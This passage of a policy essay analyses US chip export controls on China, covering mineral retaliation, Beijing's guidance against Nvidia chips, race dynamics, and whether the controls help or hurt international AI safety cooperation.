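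One CSIS paper concludes that the controls made China want its own chipmaking equipment more, but that China won't necessarily get it sooner as a result. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls began, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. Another CSIS paper, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, concludes nearly the opposite, that the controls' "principal effect" was to speed up the use of Chinese equipment and chips. The two conclusions are partly compatible, because a Chinese fab that buys a worse domestic machine on government orders is adopting Chinese technology faster, even if the machine is no better than it would otherwise have been.

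### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's controls on minerals are much better evidence of retaliation. China restricted gallium and germanium in July 2023, just after the Dutch equipment rule, but that timing was only suggestive. The evidence is stronger for 3 December 2024, when China banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. A plan for self-sufficiency would not explain a ban on exports to one country. China later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce, and Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

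Rare earths gave China more leverage. These metals are used in the powerful magnets that go into electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on China, treats the requirement as Beijing's answer to the chip controls. He says they forced Beijing to "finally get serious" about a licensing system it had been preparing since 2022.

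This is probably half right. The licences came two days after Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, so tariffs are the obvious trigger. But the chip controls may well explain why Beijing had a licensing system ready.

In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article, likens this to what the United States had long done with chips. Ten days before the announcement, BIS had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. When Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each side agreed to postpone its new rule for a year. That swap is good evidence that the two countries were now negotiating chip controls and mineral controls together.

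They still were in late 2026. On 9 November China extended its side of the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), even though Trump and Xi had met repeatedly that year. The April 2025 licence requirements for the first seven elements remained in force throughout. Triolo expects China to refuse licences for American military uses more or less permanently, which matters because US missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets.

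The controls provoked retaliation, and quiet drafting did nothing to prevent it. The retaliation also weakened the controls themselves, since China's hold over rare earths helped it regain access to American chip-design software in July 2025. But this was a fight over supply chains, and it does not show that China decided to race for more powerful AI.

### Guidance against Nvidia chips

China's last response is the strangest, because it came while Washington was loosening the controls. In July 2025, just after Trump agreed to H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. In September it told large technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In November, Reuters reported that China had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30% complete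 to remove any foreign ones. Beijing's limits on H200 imports in 2026 followed the same pattern.

Replacing imports had been official policy since at least 2015, and Shanghai had tested a requirement for 50% domestic sourcing before the government extended it nationwide. But the controls gave companies a reason to cooperate. Duchâtel and colleagues cite Zhang Xin, a researcher at a Beijing university, who argued that firms relying on the H20 risked another shortage if Washington reversed its policy again. This concern was reasonable, since Washington had banned the chip in April and allowed it in July.

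Duchâtel and colleagues report a broad view among Chinese analysts that China would keep pursuing self-reliance even if the United States eased its controls. They also warn that China tightly controls what foreigners hear, so doubts would not show up in these sources. Beijing's behaviour over the H200 suggests that the analysts were sincere. That behaviour also means that lifting the controls now would not undo any provocation they caused.

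### Did Beijing come to believe in transformative AI?

Transformative AI here means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some officials who planned the 2022 rules expected something like it, though the text of the rules gave only military and human rights reasons. If the rules convinced Beijing that such AI was coming, they may have started the race that many people fear.

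Bostrom calls this a signalling hazard, in which an action reveals something hidden about whoever takes it. Allen, the CSIS analyst, noticed the signal immediately, writing in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that the policy showed the administration believed the hype about AI's transformative potential. But people use "transformative" loosely, and companies have applied it to software that prices houses. A reader in Beijing could just as easily have concluded that Americans wanted better missiles, or wanted to keep China poor. The Chinese statements of October 2022 best fit the view that Americans wanted to keep China poor.

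China's ambitions in AI also predate the rules. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote in 2018 that China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in the field. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October rules and drew worldwide attention to AI. Any surge in Chinese interest from 2023 onwards is much easier to explain by ChatGPT than by a regulation.

DeepSeek's R1 model showed in January 2025 that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier. Afterwards, Beijing told companies to stop testing Nvidia's chips, and later left H200s waiting in Hong Kong. A government that believed in transformative AI might instead have bought every good chip it could get and given them to its best labs. The targets that Duchâtel and colleagues report for China's plan for 2026 to 2030 include 600 billion chips a year and half the world's capacity for older types of chip. Those are the aims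 of a government that wants to dominate an industry, but they are only chip targets and can't show everything its leaders think about AI.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay defending the controls, describes the heads of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek as "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that human-level AI is coming. Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that officials in Beijing know the American theory that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage over every other, but he doubts that they have thought through its implications.

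The evidence that the rules created an attention hazard about AI is weak. It is stronger for chips, but there the 2018 ban on ZTE caused most of the effect. Evidence from inside the Chinese government could change this conclusion, since leaders who had secretly become convinced of AI's importance would have little reason to announce it.

Even if Beijing did learn something, the effect on the race isn't obvious. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a game-theory paper, models competitors who may or may not know how capable their rivals are. Information about rivals can lower the risk of disaster, because competitors who find out they are far apart may compete less, but it can also raise the risk, because those who find out they are close may cut corners on safety to win. The paper also finds that races are generally more dangerous when a small lead makes victory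 much more likely.

On this model, the best outcome for the controls would have been a lead so large and obvious that neither side saw much reason to rush. The United States instead got a large lead in compute but a lead of only months in models, and R1's release made that small gap public. This could be the worst combination, with China feeling cut off and both sides believing the race is winnable. The model is, however, much simpler than the real relationship between the two countries.

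### Do the controls reduce the risk of catastrophe?

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk were arguing over the October 2022 rules within a week of their release, and they still disagree.

Supporters of the controls argue that having fewer competitors at the frontier reduces the pressure to rush, and that slower progress in China gives everyone more time to work out how to make AI safe. Several leading American developers also say they take catastrophic risk seriously and have paid for research on it, so it might be better if they built the most powerful systems first.

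The last step is weaker than it looks because it compares the stated views of American companies with an assumption about Chinese ones. As early as May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, published principles that called for cooperation to avoid a harmful AI race and for continuing research on the risks of superintelligence. Publishing principles is easy, but the same is true of making statements like the American companies'.

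Another objection is the Treasury's old one, that a cut-off would use up American leverage. Washington could in principle make sales of Nvidia chips conditional on safety standards, but that would give a Chinese lab that runs on Huawei chips no reason to comply. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, thought the Biden administration was betting that it could set China's chip industry back so far that future leverage wouldn't matter. However, nobody had shown that the United States would use the leverage for safety, and when Washington set a condition on chip sales in 2025, it asked for a share of the revenue.

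The controls could raise or lower the risk of war. China has less to lose from a war that destroys Taiwan's fabs now that the controls stop it from ordering advanced AI chips there, though the evidence on whether trade prevents wars is mixed. But if the most dangerous period is when a rising power overtakes the leading one, delaying that moment might keep the peace for longer. Triolo also warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. Beijing would first have to believe that AGI gives a decisive advantage, and Triolo doubts that it believes this yet.

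### Can the two countries still cooperate on safety?

On safety, Triolo mainly objects that the controls have blocked any international system for managing the risks of advanced AI, because no such system can work without China. He quotes Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 Amodei was a leading supporter of the controls, which Triolo regards as a reversal made when the risks Amodei had described were much more pressing.

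The controls didn't stop China from taking part in international talks on AI safety, so "blocked" is too strong. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in Britain in November 2023, two weeks after BIS tightened the chip rules. A year later Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Triolo himself attended a meeting in Paris in February 2025 at which China introduced its AI Safety and Development Institute, a network of organisations that he says is doing advanced work on testing models. None of these is a binding agreement, and there might have been more such steps without the controls.

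The damage may be easier to see between individual researchers. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies to a post by Zilan Qian, "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". Qian described American researchers who told Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and assumed the colleagues would approve. In Qian's view, calling the controls "AI safety" makes safety look like an American campaign against China, which hurts the cause of AI safety there.

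The reply accepts most of this, including that the controls create winners and losers and that Americans tend to assume their own side should be in control. But it argues that the controls still reduce risk, because fewer people end up controlling very powerful AI. It compares them to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which didn't prevent countries from cooperating on reactor safety and waste. It also says the US government can impose controls while other groups hold talks, such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China.

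The nuclear comparison is flawed because China never agreed to do without advanced chips, whereas most countries without nuclear weapons signed a treaty agreeing not to build them and got help with civilian nuclear power in return. The division-of-labour argument is more convincing, but it won't much reassure a Chinese official who suspects that American safety groups share their government's aims.

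Triolo also says that the controls' supporters can't name a security gain large enough to justify them, partly because nobody did a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rules. He is right about the missing analysis. One defender, quoted in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, answers that even with smuggling the controls "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development". This is a claim about slowing a rival, and showing that the controls improve safety would take a further argument.

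### What would the extra time buy?

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Bostrom's paper argues that in military research, a leader whose discoveries leak to its rivals may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead, because going faster mostly helps everyone reach more dangerous weapons sooner. In AI, plenty already leaks to Chinese labs through distillation. On this reasoning, the United States should have treated the controls as permission to slow down.

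It isn't clear that quiet design avoided provoking a race with China. American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still compete with each other under the export controls, so frontier AI might advance at much the same speed even if China were out of the race.

A more modest version of the argument, that the controls provide time to prepare, holds up better. Chinese labs release many of their best models openly, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Triolo acknowledges that some Chinese models have lacked the safeguards against help with biological or nuclear weapons that companies such as Anthropic prioritize. If Chinese models trail by about seven months, governments and companies have roughly that long to find out what a new capability can do and prepare for it before anyone can download it. The controls' benefit is whatever part of that delay they cause.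 This argument doesn't depend on export controls stopping frontier AI from spreading, which Graylin and Rosenwasser think they can't do.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes a compromise. The United States would stop all sales of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent them widely, with monitoring for dangerous uses. Chinese labs could then compete without owning the chips. Its author admits that Beijing would find the arrangement condescending. In 2026 BIS did nearly the reverse, opening the way for H200 sales in January and restricting large rentals in November.
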